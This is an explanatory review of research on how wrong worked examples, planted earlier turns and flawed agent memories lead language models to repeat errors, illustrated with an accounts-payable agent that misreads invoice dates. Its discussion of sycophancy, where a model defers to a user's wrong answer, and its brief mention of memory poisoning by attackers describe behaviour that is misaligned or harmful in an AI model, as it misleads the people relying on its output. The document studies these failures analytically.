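# Misleading in-context demonstrations and error propagation in agent memory

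## How language models use context and how agents store memory

A large language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Mistakes already in the text therefore influence what the model writes next. A worked example with a wrong answer, or an earlier reply in which the model made a mistake, often leads it to repeat the error on a question it would otherwise get right. This problem matters more as agents become more common. Agents are programs in which a language model carries out long tasks with software tools and keeps records for later use. An error in such a record can affect the agent's work long after the task that produced it.

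### Prediction from context

A survey, *In-context Learning with Retrieved Demonstrations for Language Models* (2024), sets out the underlying arithmetic. A language model splits the probability of a whole text into a chain of predictions, each of which depends on everything before it:

p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each w is a token. The formula does not mark earlier tokens as true or false, or identify who wrote them. Training can teach a model to discount dubious text, but the model can only do so through the same token predictions that produce the rest of its output.

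Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns a passage into probabilities. Those weights stay fixed once the model is in use, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, and most designs have no editable long-term memory. The model therefore has two sources of information for any task: what training left in its weights, and the context, which is all the text it reads before writing its next output. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* uses "context" in the same sense.

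A model can pick up a task from its context alone, with no change to its weights. This is called in-context learning, and its best-known test is in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, a context containing demonstrations, which are worked examples that pair an input with its answer, followed by a last input for the model to complete. On a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with an instruction and no demonstration, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with as many as would fit. The gain from demonstrations often grew with model size. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns something new from the examples or recognises a pattern from training.

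The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a few-shot prompt, which contains several demonstrations, as supplying "a pattern that maps some inputs to the corresponding outputs". If the prompt pairs "05/06/2026" with "6 May 2026", a model that continues the pattern will turn "08/06/2026" into 6 August. That is correct for an American invoice, but on a British invoice the date is 8 June, so the model's answer is about two months late. The model makes this error by following the pattern in the prompt, which is also how it benefits from good demonstrations.

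### Turns, prefills and scratchpads

Chat assistants lay out the context as a series of turns, messages that alternate between the user and the model. The model does not retain the conversation between replies. *Create a Message*, Anthropic's manual page for developers, describes a basic arrangement in which the developer's software sends the earlier turns with each new request and the model writes the next one. The model's own earlier turns are sent as ordinary text, so a researcher can write a turn that the model never produced, label it as the model's, and see how the model continues.

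A prefill is text that someone else writes as the opening of the model's current reply, which the model then has to continue. Anthropic's manual gives the example of a multiple-choice question about the Greek name for the sun, followed by a reply that already begins "The best answer is (". The model will almost certainly supply a letter next. If the prefill continued with "(A) Sol, because", it would commit the model to the Latin name before the model generated any tokens. Some of Anthropic's models now reject prefills and return an error.

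Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, in what is called a scratchpad or chain of thought. A thinking model is one that developers have trained to reason at length in this way through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. The scratchpad becomes part of the context as the model writes it, so an early mistake can affect both the later reasoning and the answer. It can also remain in the context after the reply. Anthropic, for example, returns Claude's reasoning to developers in encrypted blocks, which they send back with later turns. For some accounts and models, Anthropic's system now refuses a request if anyone has altered the messages before a block, unless the developer drops that block. Such rules limit what outside researchers can insert into closed models, and the limits vary by model.

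### The agent loop

An agent is a model that repeatedly calls tools and reads the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software builds a prompt from its instructions and the user's request and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the software runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn, which ends when the model produces its final message, may involve hundreds of tool calls. Each new prompt contains the old one word for word, with the latest steps added at the end.

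Suppose an agent schedules payments for an accounts department. It calls a tool to open an invoice from a British supplier, which gives an issue date of 14/04/2026 and a due date of 05/06/2026. The supplier must write the day first, because there is no fourteenth month, so payment is due on 5 June. The agent overlooks this and schedules the payment for 6 May. The payment tool accepts the date because it is valid, and returns a confirmation. The agent then reports that the job is done.

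After the agent misreads the date, the wrong date stays in its context for every later step of the task. If the agent then writes a cash-flow forecast, its context will contain "6 May" twice, in its own request and in the tool's confirmation. Researchers use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to become more likely to make errors when its context contains its own earlier errors.

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, and an agent that runs for hours will fill it. Codex then compacts the conversation by replacing the full history with a shorter stand-in, which loses some of the evidence. AAIF's *Agent memory*, an industry foundation's overview of current designs, warns that a mistaken conclusion can survive compaction after the material behind it has left the context. In the accounts example, a summary might well keep "payment scheduled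 for 6 May" and drop the issue date that proves it wrong.

### Trajectories and lessons

When the task ends, the context normally goes with it. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, states that each session begins with a fresh context window. Anything that is to carry over has to sit in storage outside the model and come back as text. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, put this into a formula for an agent's choice of action at step t:

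aₜ ~ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ), where mₜ = Retrieve(M, oₜ)

The model π samples an action a given its standing instructions I, its latest observation o and material m that the agent has retrieved from its memory store M. Memory changes the agent's behaviour only by changing the model's input; the weights stay the same.

An agent can fill its memory store with whole trajectories. A trajectory is the ordered record of the agent's actions and observations in one attempt at a task. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that store trajectories in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*. Each agent's memory is a list of past tasks, each paired with what the agent did. When a new task arrives, the agent retrieves the pairs whose tasks are most similar to it. A common way to measure similarity is to convert each task description into a long list of numbers, with similar descriptions getting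 similar numbers, and measure the angle between the two lists. The agent that queries hospital records retrieved four pairs, the one that classifies attacks on networked devices retrieved three, and the driving agent retrieved one. The retrieved pairs go into the context as demonstrations, and afterwards the agent may add its new attempt to the store.

The similarity score compares the new task with the old one and does not take into account whether the old attempt succeeded. Suppose a second invoice from the British supplier arrives a week later, issued on 21/04/2026 and due on 08/06/2026. The best match in the store is last week's invoice, with its misread date and a confirmation that makes the attempt look successful. The context now contains a worked example in which the agent read this supplier's date with the month first. If the agent follows that example, the payment due on 8 June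 goes out on 6 August. If it then stores this attempt too, the next search can find two matching examples of the same mistake. Xiong and colleagues call this process error propagation.

Agents can instead store lessons, which are rules, summaries or skills that a model has drawn from trajectories. Luo and colleagues distinguish reflection, in which the model critiques or corrects a single trajectory, from a more ambitious step, in which it compares many similar trajectories and extracts rules much shorter than the trajectories themselves. Rewriting trajectories or older lessons into new lessons is called consolidation. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) describes its own method, which turns raw trajectories into abstract tips, as a form of consolidation. Commercial products also store lessons. Claude Code writes notes for itself from users' corrections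 and preferences, and loads them at the start of every conversation. Anthropic's *Dreams* describes a trial feature that produces a reorganised store from an agent's old notes and transcripts of past sessions. The feature is meant to address the duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries that accumulate when notes are written one session at a time.

Our accounts agent might distil its first attempt into the lesson "This supplier writes dates with the month first." Storing this lesson is worse than storing the trajectory for two reasons. The trajectory still contains the issue date of 14/04/2026, so a careful reader could catch the mistake, but the lesson leaves that evidence out. The lesson also generalises from one invoice to every invoice from the supplier. The error here was already in the attempt, but consolidation can also introduce new ones. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When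 Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports faulty lessons even where the agent had correct solutions to work from.

Both kinds of record end up as text in the context. A retrieved trajectory is a demonstration, since it consists of an input followed by a response. A lesson reads more like an instruction, but it also works by shifting the model's predictions, and the model can ignore it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude treats Claude Code's notes as context, "not enforced configuration". Experiments on ordinary prompts, without an agent, are therefore relevant to agent memory. They isolate the last step, where a model reads a flawed record and responds to it.

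### Comparing clean and contaminated contexts

In most of those experiments, the researcher gives a model the same task twice, once with a clean context and once with a context that contains an error, and compares the results. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, write the two conditions as y ~ π(· | x) and y′ ~ π(· | x, c), where x is the question, c is the added context, and y and y′ are the model's answers. For the accounts agent, x would be the second invoice and c the record of the first.

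Nam and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 43 spatial reasoning problems. Accuracy dropped by 39% on average when the user suggested a wrong answer, and by 37% when the wrong answer appeared in the model's earlier turns. The size of the drop depends on the choice of tasks. For a separate programming test, they picked 50 problems that each model had failed on its first try, so the drop in that test is weak evidence about problems that the model can normally solve.

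A fall in accuracy also doesn't show whether the misleading content caused it, because a contaminated context is usually longer, and models retrieve information less accurately as the context grows. Counting how often the model gives the planted answer helps separate the two effects. Nam and colleagues did this with seven smaller models on hard science questions with four options, choosing the planted answer at random from the three wrong ones. If the planted answer had no influence, about a third of the models' wrong answers would match it by chance. After ten earlier turns with the planted answer, between 75% and 99% of wrong answers matched it, which length alone cannot explain.

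Another safeguard is to keep the added material and correct only the error in it. Xiong and colleagues let the driving agent retrieve the same records as before but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. Because the two runs differ in very little besides the quality of the records, this is a stronger test than a comparison with an empty context.

Nam and colleagues say that a model recovers if it solves a problem as well with bad context as it would have without it. The accounts agent recovers if it retrieves the misleading record but still uses the issue date on the new invoice and schedules the payment for 8 June. Self-correction is the separate skill of getting a problem right on a later attempt after failing it unaided. The training method that Nam and colleagues tried improved recovery a good deal but did not reliably improve self-correction, so a model that has learned to disregard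 a wrong answer may still be unable to find the right one.

### Honest and planted mistakes

The errors in the driving agent's memory were unintentional mistakes it had made in earlier tasks. Nam and colleagues inserted errors on purpose, but to imitate unintentional mistakes, such as a user misremembering a theorem or overlooking a bug in the model's code. For their open-ended mathematics and programming problems, they inserted the mistake that the model itself made most often. Other researchers study memory poisoning, in which an attacker deliberately plants false or harmful records in an agent's memory, for instance through a web page that the agent reads.

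An attacker who wanted the British supplier paid late could plant the same sentence about months that the agent wrote by accident, and the model would process it the same way. The two cases differ in how the record got there, and therefore in what might keep it out. Checking where a record came from might stop the attacker's version. It would not stop the honest mistake, because that record comes from the agent itself, and the same model may well accept it when asked to review it.

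## Experiments with wrong worked examples in the prompt

An agent uses the trajectories it retrieves from memory as demonstrations, so the simplest way to study the effect of a flawed one is to put a wrong worked example in an ordinary prompt. Researchers have done this since at least 2022. Two well-known early papers seem to contradict each other. One found that wrong answers in the examples hardly matter, and the other found that they can make a model give the opposite of the right answer.

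### Random labels and flipped labels

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether the answers in demonstrations have to be right. They used six models, the largest being GPT-3, on classification and multiple-choice tasks such as labelling a review positive or negative. Each prompt held 16 demonstrations, with either the correct answers (labels) or labels drawn at random from the possible ones. Random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 points for nearly every model. The average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice, and prompts with random labels still generally beat prompts with no demonstrations.

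Other changes did more damage, such as replacing the example inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus, which lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most of the set-ups Min and colleagues tried. They concluded that a model takes the format, the range of possible labels and the kind of input from its demonstrations, and relies on training for the link between input and label. Their data already contained an exception, GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, which lost nearly 10 points in classification when every label was wrong.

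A year later, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, flipped the labels instead of scrambling them. In a fully flipped prompt, every positive review is labeled "negative" and vice versa. They still scored the model's answers against the true labels, so a model that ignored the examples would keep its score, a confused one would drop to 50%, and one that had learned the reversed rule would fall well below 50%. With 16 examples per class, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The accuracy of small models barely changed, and GPT-3's fell only to about chance.

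The two papers report different tests, on mostly different models. In a two-class task, a random label is right half the time, so 16 randomly labeled examples include about eight right ones and eight wrong ones. These support the true rule and the reversed rule equally, so the model falls back on what it learned in training. Fully flipped labels all support the reversed rule. Wei and colleagues raised the share of flipped labels in steps from 0 to 100%, and random labels correspond to 50%. The largest model Min and colleagues used was GPT-3, which Wei and colleagues class with the small models because its accuracy never fell below chance.

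Model size is a poor predictor of whether a model follows flipped labels. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that two models with only 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks about understanding a given text. But in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), small models matched the flipped label in 51.6% and 52.6% of cases on two sets of film reviews, which is about chance. The task also matters. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did very poorly when "yes" and "no" were swapped in a puzzle about whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point.

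Instruction tuning, which is further training on tasks phrased as instructions, doesn't always protect a model from flipped labels. Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31% with flipped labels, while Flan-PaLM, its instruction-tuned version, never dropped below chance. But text-davinci-002, which also belongs to an instruction-tuned family, fell to 22.5%.

### Where the wrong answer arises inside the model

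Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, looked inside the models to find where they go wrong. The researchers gave 11 models demonstrations from 14 text classification datasets, up to 40 per prompt for most models. In the wrong prompts, they rotated the labels by a fixed rule, so every input of one class had the same false label. In a toy task with the labels "plant/vegetable", "sport" and "animal", all the vegetables might be labeled "sport". With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower with the rotated labels than with the correct ones. On most datasets, the gap grew as the researchers added demonstrations.

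A gap like this does not prove that the model copied the error, since correct examples can also lower accuracy. In *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt*, Qiu, Peng and colleagues (2026) altered the inputs of demonstrations but kept every answer right, and accuracy still dropped substantially, especially for smaller models and harder tasks. To test for copying, Halawi and colleagues counted how often a model chose the rotated label in particular, the same kind of count that Nam and colleagues later used. On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J's rate had doubled by the fortieth example.

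A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers for every token. After the last layer, a final step turns these numbers into probabilities for the next token. Halawi and colleagues also applied that final step to the intermediate layers, a technique known as the logit lens, to see what the model would have answered if it had stopped early. Accuracy was similar with correct and wrong examples through the early layers, then diverged at what they call the critical layer. In GPT-J, this happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. After the critical layer, accuracy improved with correct examples and declined with wrong ones. They named this decline overthinking.

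They then switched off parts of the model. With wrong examples, the full GPT-J scored 37.4%. Setting every layer after the sixteenth to zero raised this to 47.7%, and lowered the score by only 1.5 points when the examples were correct. The effect came almost entirely from the attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Zeroing only the late attention heads gave 47.6%, while zeroing only the late layers' other main components gave 38.0%. These are the paper's most striking figures, but other models improved less. Zeroing the late layers gained 2.7 points in GPT2-XL and less than one point in the 20-billion-weight GPT-NeoX, which is within the margin of error.

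The heads that Halawi and colleagues suspected resemble a known type, the induction head. Given the sequence A B C A B, an induction head finds the token that followed the earlier B and makes C more likely to come next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains how this works in a two-layer model, where heads in an earlier layer first mark each token with the one before it, and cautions that the mechanism is more complex in larger models. A "false induction head" matches by category instead of by exact word. When the new input is "beet", it attends to the label "sport" that followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale". To find such heads, Halawi and colleagues gave each one a score:

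PM = Σ Att(x, yᵢ) over examples in x's class − 1/(L − 1) × Σ Att(x, yᵢ) over all other examples

Att(x, yᵢ) is the head's attention to example i's label yᵢ when the model processes the new input x, and L is the number of labels. A head scores high if it concentrates its attention on the labels of examples similar to the new input.

Halawi and colleagues took GPT-J's five highest-scoring heads on the toy task, about 1% of its heads, and set them to zero. Across the 14 real datasets, this closed an average of 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples, and lowered accuracy with correct examples by an average of 1.3 points. On one hate-speech dataset, that drop was 6 points. Zeroing five random heads barely helped and sometimes widened the gap. They chose the heads using only the toy task, so the result can't come from picking heads that happened to help on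 the real datasets. About three-fifths of the gap remained, possibly because they missed some of the responsible parts or because setting a head to zero itself disrupts the model.

An accuracy of 37% cannot show whether the right answer never appeared in the model or appeared in intermediate layers and then disappeared. The logit lens indicates that the second often happened in GPT-J. The zeroing experiments add evidence about the cause, because they change one part of the model while keeping the prompt the same.

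A model may give a wrong answer because the examples in its prompt do, or because the prompt mentions someone's opinion, and internal evidence can also help tell these causes apart. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) identified the ten heads most involved in deferring to a stated opinion in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only seven of the model's 1,024 heads met the paper's two criteria for an induction head, and none of the ten was among them. Switching off the heads that copy from the examples would therefore probably leave the deference in place.

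Copying does not explain every mistake that a model makes after seeing wrong examples. Suppose a prompt contains sums that are all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5. A model that continues with 3 + 3 = 7 cannot have copied the 7, because it appears in none of the examples. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) traced this kind of behaviour to heads that work much like false induction heads but carry a rule, "add one", instead of a label. The accounts agent makes the same type of mistake when it schedules the second invoice for 6 August. That date appears nowhere in the record it retrieved, but the agent has picked up the habit of reading the month first.

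### Errors in real code

Halawi and colleagues made their wrong examples artificially. Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, studied mistakes made by human programmers. They collected 100,000 Python files from GitHub, cut each one off where a function's body should begin, and had models from the CodeGen family write the body. An automatic checker then listed the errors in the human-written part and in the model's part. The table gives their results for the CodeGen model with 2 billion weights. The third column is calculated from the rate and ratio they report.

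| Type of error | Error rate when the context has the same error | Error rate when it does not | Ratio | Share of the model's errors with the same error in the context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefined name | 26.3% | 3.4% | 7.8 | 26.0% |
| Unused variable | 14.1% | 1.7% | 8.5 | 8.6% |
| Format string with nothing to fill in | 20.6% | 0.10% | 215.5 | 35.1% |
| Name redefined before use | 2.4% | 0.12% | 21.2 | 22.3% |
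| Local variable used before it has a value | 7.0% | 0.06% | 108.7 | 1.1% |

Ding and colleagues suggest that in-context learning is the likely cause, and some of the effect probably is imitation. But they did not change the files, and files that contain an error differ from other files in many ways. The ratio of 215 is for format strings (text with slots for values) that have no slots. This error can only occur in a file that uses format strings, and in such a file the model is also more likely to write them, and so to get one wrong. Much of the ratio could reflect how often a file uses format strings. Undefined names have a similar problem. If a program receives some of its names from elsewhere while it runs, the checker may flag both the human's code and a correct completion.

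An experiment would take each file, repair the error, have the model write the function again and compare the two completions. Halawi and colleagues did the equivalent with labels, so their effects, though smaller, are better evidence of cause. The code study is more realistic, and the last column shows that most of the model's errors, between 65% and 99% depending on the type, occurred in files with no such error in the context.

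### Consistent errors and scattered errors

*MIR-Bench* (Yan, Ling and colleagues, 2025) found that models can tolerate many wrong examples in a prompt. The test shows a model a list of inputs and outputs from an unknown function, such as one that rearranges the letters of a word, and asks for the output for a new input. The researchers ran 15 models on 300 such functions with 64, 256 or 1,024 examples, and corrupted between 1/64 and 3/4 of them. Accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight examples was wrong, and the paper describes it as still "decent" when three in four were. Warning the models that some examples were wrong, or giving the exact number, generally made no significant difference.

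The models must have used the examples to do this, because the examples were their only source of information about the unknown function. The models in Min and colleagues' study may have ignored the examples, since models already learn in training what a positive review looks like.

The likely reason is how Yan and colleagues made the errors. They replaced the correct output in each corrupted example with the output of another, randomly drawn example of the same function. With 64 examples and three-quarters of them wrong, 16 examples still follow the true rule and 48 follow no rule, so the true function is the only pattern that many examples share. Had all 48 followed one false rule, they would have outnumbered the correct examples three to one. If this explanation is right, consistent errors would mislead a model more than scattered ones, which average out.

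Halawi and colleagues' data allow a partial check of this explanation. Besides the rotated labels, they tried random labels and prompts in which half the labels were correct and half rotated. GPT-J's accuracy gap at 40 examples was 0.28 with every label rotated, 0.15 with random labels and 0.12 with half of them correct. Scattered errors did about half the damage, which fits the explanation, but these prompts also contained fewer errors. If the gap rose in proportion to the number of wrong labels, it would be 0.14 for a half-correct prompt. For random labels, it would be 0.14 in a two-class task and larger with three or more classes, where a random label is wrong more often. The observed gaps are only slightly smaller than this predicts, so the number of wrong labels explains them almost as well.

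A proper test would keep the number of wrong labels fixed and vary only their consistency. In a three-class task, for example, every label could be wrong in both conditions. One condition would give each class the same false label throughout, and the other would choose randomly between the class's two false labels each time. Neither paper reports this comparison. There is good evidence that models learn a pattern from consistent errors, since GPT-J came to favour the rotated label in particular. The evidence that scattered errors average out comes mainly from *MIR-Bench*, whose tasks are very different.

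The number of wrong examples needed to do harm also varies. In *MIR-Bench*, the share of wrong examples mattered, but their total number mostly did not. In *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought* (2025), which used demonstrations with written-out reasoning, false reasoning made little difference with four or five demonstrations, but with 40, accuracy halved on a test about dates and on a set of school mathematics problems. Finding little harm with a few demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that wrong examples won't harm an agent whose memory keeps growing.

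Consistent errors are more worrying in agents than varied ones. Halawi and colleagues point out that people often err systematically, like an inexperienced programmer who always uses the same wrong method name. The accounts agent does the same when it reads the month first in every date, so every record it stores supports the same false rule.

### Imitated error as Bayesian inference

One theory of these results is that the model infers what kind of text it is reading. Training gives it expectations about texts in general, and each example shifts them. Min and colleagues credit Xie and colleagues (2022) with the formal version, which treats in-context learning as a form of Bayesian inference.

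Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a model has learned that some authors of worked examples are careful and get 5% of their answers wrong, and that others are careless and get 50% wrong. Careful authors outnumber careless ones by 99 to 1. Before the model has seen any examples, the error rate it should expect is

0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 5.5%

A wrong example is ten times as likely to come from a careless author as from a careful one (50% against 5%), so each one multiplies the odds of carelessness by ten. Three wrong examples take those odds from 1:99 to 1,000:99, which is a probability of about 91%. The expected error rate for the next answer becomes

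0.91 × 50% + 0.09 × 5% ≈ 46%

The expected error rate rises steeply, to 9% after one wrong example, 28% after two and 46% after three. Correct examples lower it slowly. A careful author gets 95% of examples right and a careless one 50%, so each correct example is only 1.9 times as likely to come from the careful author. It takes between three and four correct examples to offset one wrong one. A model that predicts how such a document continues will reproduce the author's errors, even where it could have worked out the right answer.

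Some evidence supports this kind of theory. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) fitted a belief-updating formula to a model's behaviour on financial news with flipped labels. The formula's predictions for held-out cases correlated at 0.96 with the probability the model gave the flipped label. The model needed many more examples to adopt flipped labels than to adopt a persona.

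The two-author version cannot explain text-davinci-002, though, which was wrong on 77.5% of the test questions. If a careless author is wrong half the time, the expected error rate never exceeds 50%. The theory needs another kind of author, who deliberately reverses the labels 95% of the time. If such authors are 10,000 times rarer than careless ones, and each wrong example multiplies their relative odds by 1.9, then after 16 wrong examples they are about three times as likely as a careless author. That would fit the large number of examples that flipping requires. But if we can add new kinds of author and choose how common they are, we can fit almost any result afterwards. The theory does not explain in advance why PaLM followed flipped labels and Flan-PaLM did not.

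The illustration also cannot account for the correct demonstrations that did harm in Qiu and colleagues' tests, because in it a correct example can only lower the expected error rate. Nor does it explain why GPT-J's middle layers favour the right answer but its later layers do not. Finally, it describes how a document is likely to continue, which is not what users want from an assistant. Someone who concludes that an author is careless can still give the right answer. Explaining why a model trained to be helpful would still match the author's error rate requires looking at its training, which the arithmetic leaves out.

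### Thinking models

Most of the models discussed so far date from before 2025 and answered without reasoning at length. Few studies have directly tested thinking models on wrong worked examples. *MIR-Bench* included two early thinking models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. Like most of the other models, both were robust to scattered errors, except that o1-mini's results changed when the prompt held 1,024 examples.

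There are reasons to expect thinking to help and reasons to expect it to hurt. *From Harm to Help* (2025), which studies why worked reasoning can backfire in thinking models, splits the process into two stages:

p(y, z | x, D) = p(z | x, D) × p(y | x, z, D)

Here x is the question, D the demonstrations, z the scratchpad and y the answer. The demonstrations appear in both factors on the right, so a wrong example can distort the reasoning, and it can also distort the answer even when the reasoning is sound. The scratchpad gives the model a chance to notice the error, but also another place to imitate it.

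The results are mixed and mostly concern related questions. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) found that thinking models outperformed other models of similar size when the prompt contained solutions taken from a dataset, and suggests that their own reasoning makes them less sensitive to poorly matched examples. Those examples were poorly matched to the model, but not necessarily wrong. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026), correct examples taught models to report what a picture showed even when it conflicted with general knowledge. Turning on thinking improved one small model and made no consistent difference to the others. If thinking doesn't reliably change how easily examples override a model's training, it may not reliably protect the model from wrong examples.

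The most informative recent test reverses the problem by pairing reliable examples with a description that may be false. In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) asked models to estimate an unknown average from a few sample numbers. The prompt also described where the average was likely to lie and said this description had a 10% chance of being wrong. They measured the description's value as the number of extra samples that would have improved the estimate equally. It was worth 5.0 samples to an ideal Bayesian predictor, but only 0.3 to one that stayed 90% confident in the description regardless of the samples. With reasoning on, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6 matched the ideal, and Claude Haiku 5.5 reached about two-thirds of it. With reasoning off, the description was worth only about one sample to GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.6.

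So recent models can discount a doubtful source roughly as much as they should, provided they reason first. But the prompt helped them considerably by stating the risk of error as a number and spelling out what would be true if the description was wrong, and they could check the description against the samples. The accounts agent gets no such warning with the lesson "This supplier writes dates with the month first", and if it also retrieves its old trajectories, they agree with the lesson.

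## Experiments with wrong answers placed in earlier turns

A demonstration shows the model an answer to a different question, whereas an earlier turn is part of the same conversation, and the chat format labels it as the user's or the model's. A wrong answer in an earlier turn can therefore mislead the model in two ways. If the accounts agent's first payment request says "6 May" and the agent copies that date into its next message, it is imitating the earlier answer, as models do with demonstrations. If a manager writes "This one is due on 6 May, isn't it?" and the agent agrees, it is deferring to the user, which researchers call sycophancy. Both produce the same wrong date, so measuring accuracy alone cannot distinguish them.

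### Wrong answers from the user and from the model itself

Nam and colleagues ran the most direct study, testing wrong answers from both the user and the assistant. In the user condition, the user ends the question by suggesting a wrong answer. In the assistant condition, the conversation starts with the question and a wrong reply, and this exchange is repeated up to ten times before the user asks the question once more. The user never says whether the replies were right. The researchers tested three commercial models and seven open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The tasks covered programming, spatial reasoning, six multiple-choice benchmarks, controversial claims and open-ended questions.

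The average drops of 37% and 39% in spatial reasoning mentioned earlier are relative. They equal about 20 and 22 percentage points, and the size of the drop varies widely between models.

| Model | Accuracy with no planted answer | After two wrong turns by the model | After one wrong suggestion by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |
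| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |

GPT-4.1 lost nearly two-thirds of its score to two planted turns, while Sonnet 4.6 lost 5 points.

In programming, accuracy fell by 36% on average after five planted turns with a faulty program and by 45% after a user suggested a faulty program. These are probably relative drops, since the paper reports them alongside the spatial figures, which are relative. The test used only problems that each model had first failed, so the starting scores were presumably low, and even a small loss in points would be a large relative drop.

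In the assistant condition, the format of the planted replies may have lowered performance in addition to their wrong answers. In the spatial test, these replies gave only a final answer in bold, with no working. A model that imitates this format will skip its own working and may do worse for that reason alone. A control with equally terse but harmless replies would show whether it does. The user condition doesn't have this problem, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as badly there, so the format is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

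### Copying, confidence and prior ability

On the four-option science questions, the planted answer made up 45% of Gemma-2-2B's wrong answers after two planted turns, 94% after five and 98% after ten. Chance would give about a third. Qwen3-4B reached 87% after only two planted turns. Gemma-2-2B is a weak model for this test. It scored 13.6% without any planted turns, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had little relevant knowledge to counteract the planted answers.

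Nam and colleagues chose these planted options at random. In the spatial test, if a model always solved the problem, they planted a random whole number between 0 and 100. A model's natural mistakes are plausible to it, and they may well be harder to recover from than random ones.

The planted answers also made the models more uniform. For 50 of the science questions, the researchers drew 50 answers per question and computed the entropy:

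H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers that chose option i. Entropy is 2 bits if the model spreads its answers evenly over four options and 0 if it always gives the same one. Gemma-2-9B averaged 0.86 bits with no planted answer, 0.20 after five wrong turns and 0 after ten, when it gave the same answer all 50 times on every question. Correct planted answers lowered entropy by nearly the same amount, to 0.16 bits after five turns. Drawing several answers and taking the most common one is therefore a poor check once the context contains an answer, because the samples will agree whether or not that answer is right.

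Nam and colleagues conclude that the ability to solve a problem unaided gives a model little protection against a planted wrong answer. For each model, they computed the rank correlation across problems between accuracy with and without the planted answer. The correlation would be 1 if the problems kept their order of difficulty, and near 0 if unaided accuracy did not predict accuracy with the planted answer. For GPT-4.1, it was 0.13 after two planted turns. For the seven small models, it was between 0.23 and 0.47, and it was lower in all of them after ten turns.

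The conclusion fits the other two commercial models less well. After two planted turns, the correlation was 0.52 for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so both models mostly still did best on the problems they solved reliably on their own. Prior ability may protect stronger models more, but three commercial models are too few to establish that, and all ten models in the study predate the current generation.

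### Conversations that go wrong without planted errors

Models also make mistakes in earlier turns on their own, particularly when they answer before they have all the facts. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one turn at a time. One problem asks how long a boy needs to build up 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours. The right answer is five, because eight snowballs melt each hour.

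Across 15 models and six tasks, scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, when models received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. GPT-4.1's accuracy in writing database queries fell from 93% to 46%. Models that received all the pieces as a single list kept 95% of their original score, so rewording was not the main cause of the drop. The two thinking models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others.

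Most of the decline was in reliability. Laban and colleagues ran every instruction ten times and compared the 90th percentile of each model's scores with the 10th. The 90th percentile fell by 16%, while the gap between the two more than doubled, so a model that failed in one conversation could often have solved the same problem in another.

The researchers suspect that models rely too heavily on their own premature answers. In programming and mathematics, conversations in which the model first attempted a full answer in the opening fifth averaged 30.9 points, against 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. The two groups of conversations may have involved problems of different difficulty, so the gap doesn't prove that early answers lowered the scores. Correct programs were also 27% longer when the model wrote them over several turns, which suggests that they contained leftover material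 from earlier turns.

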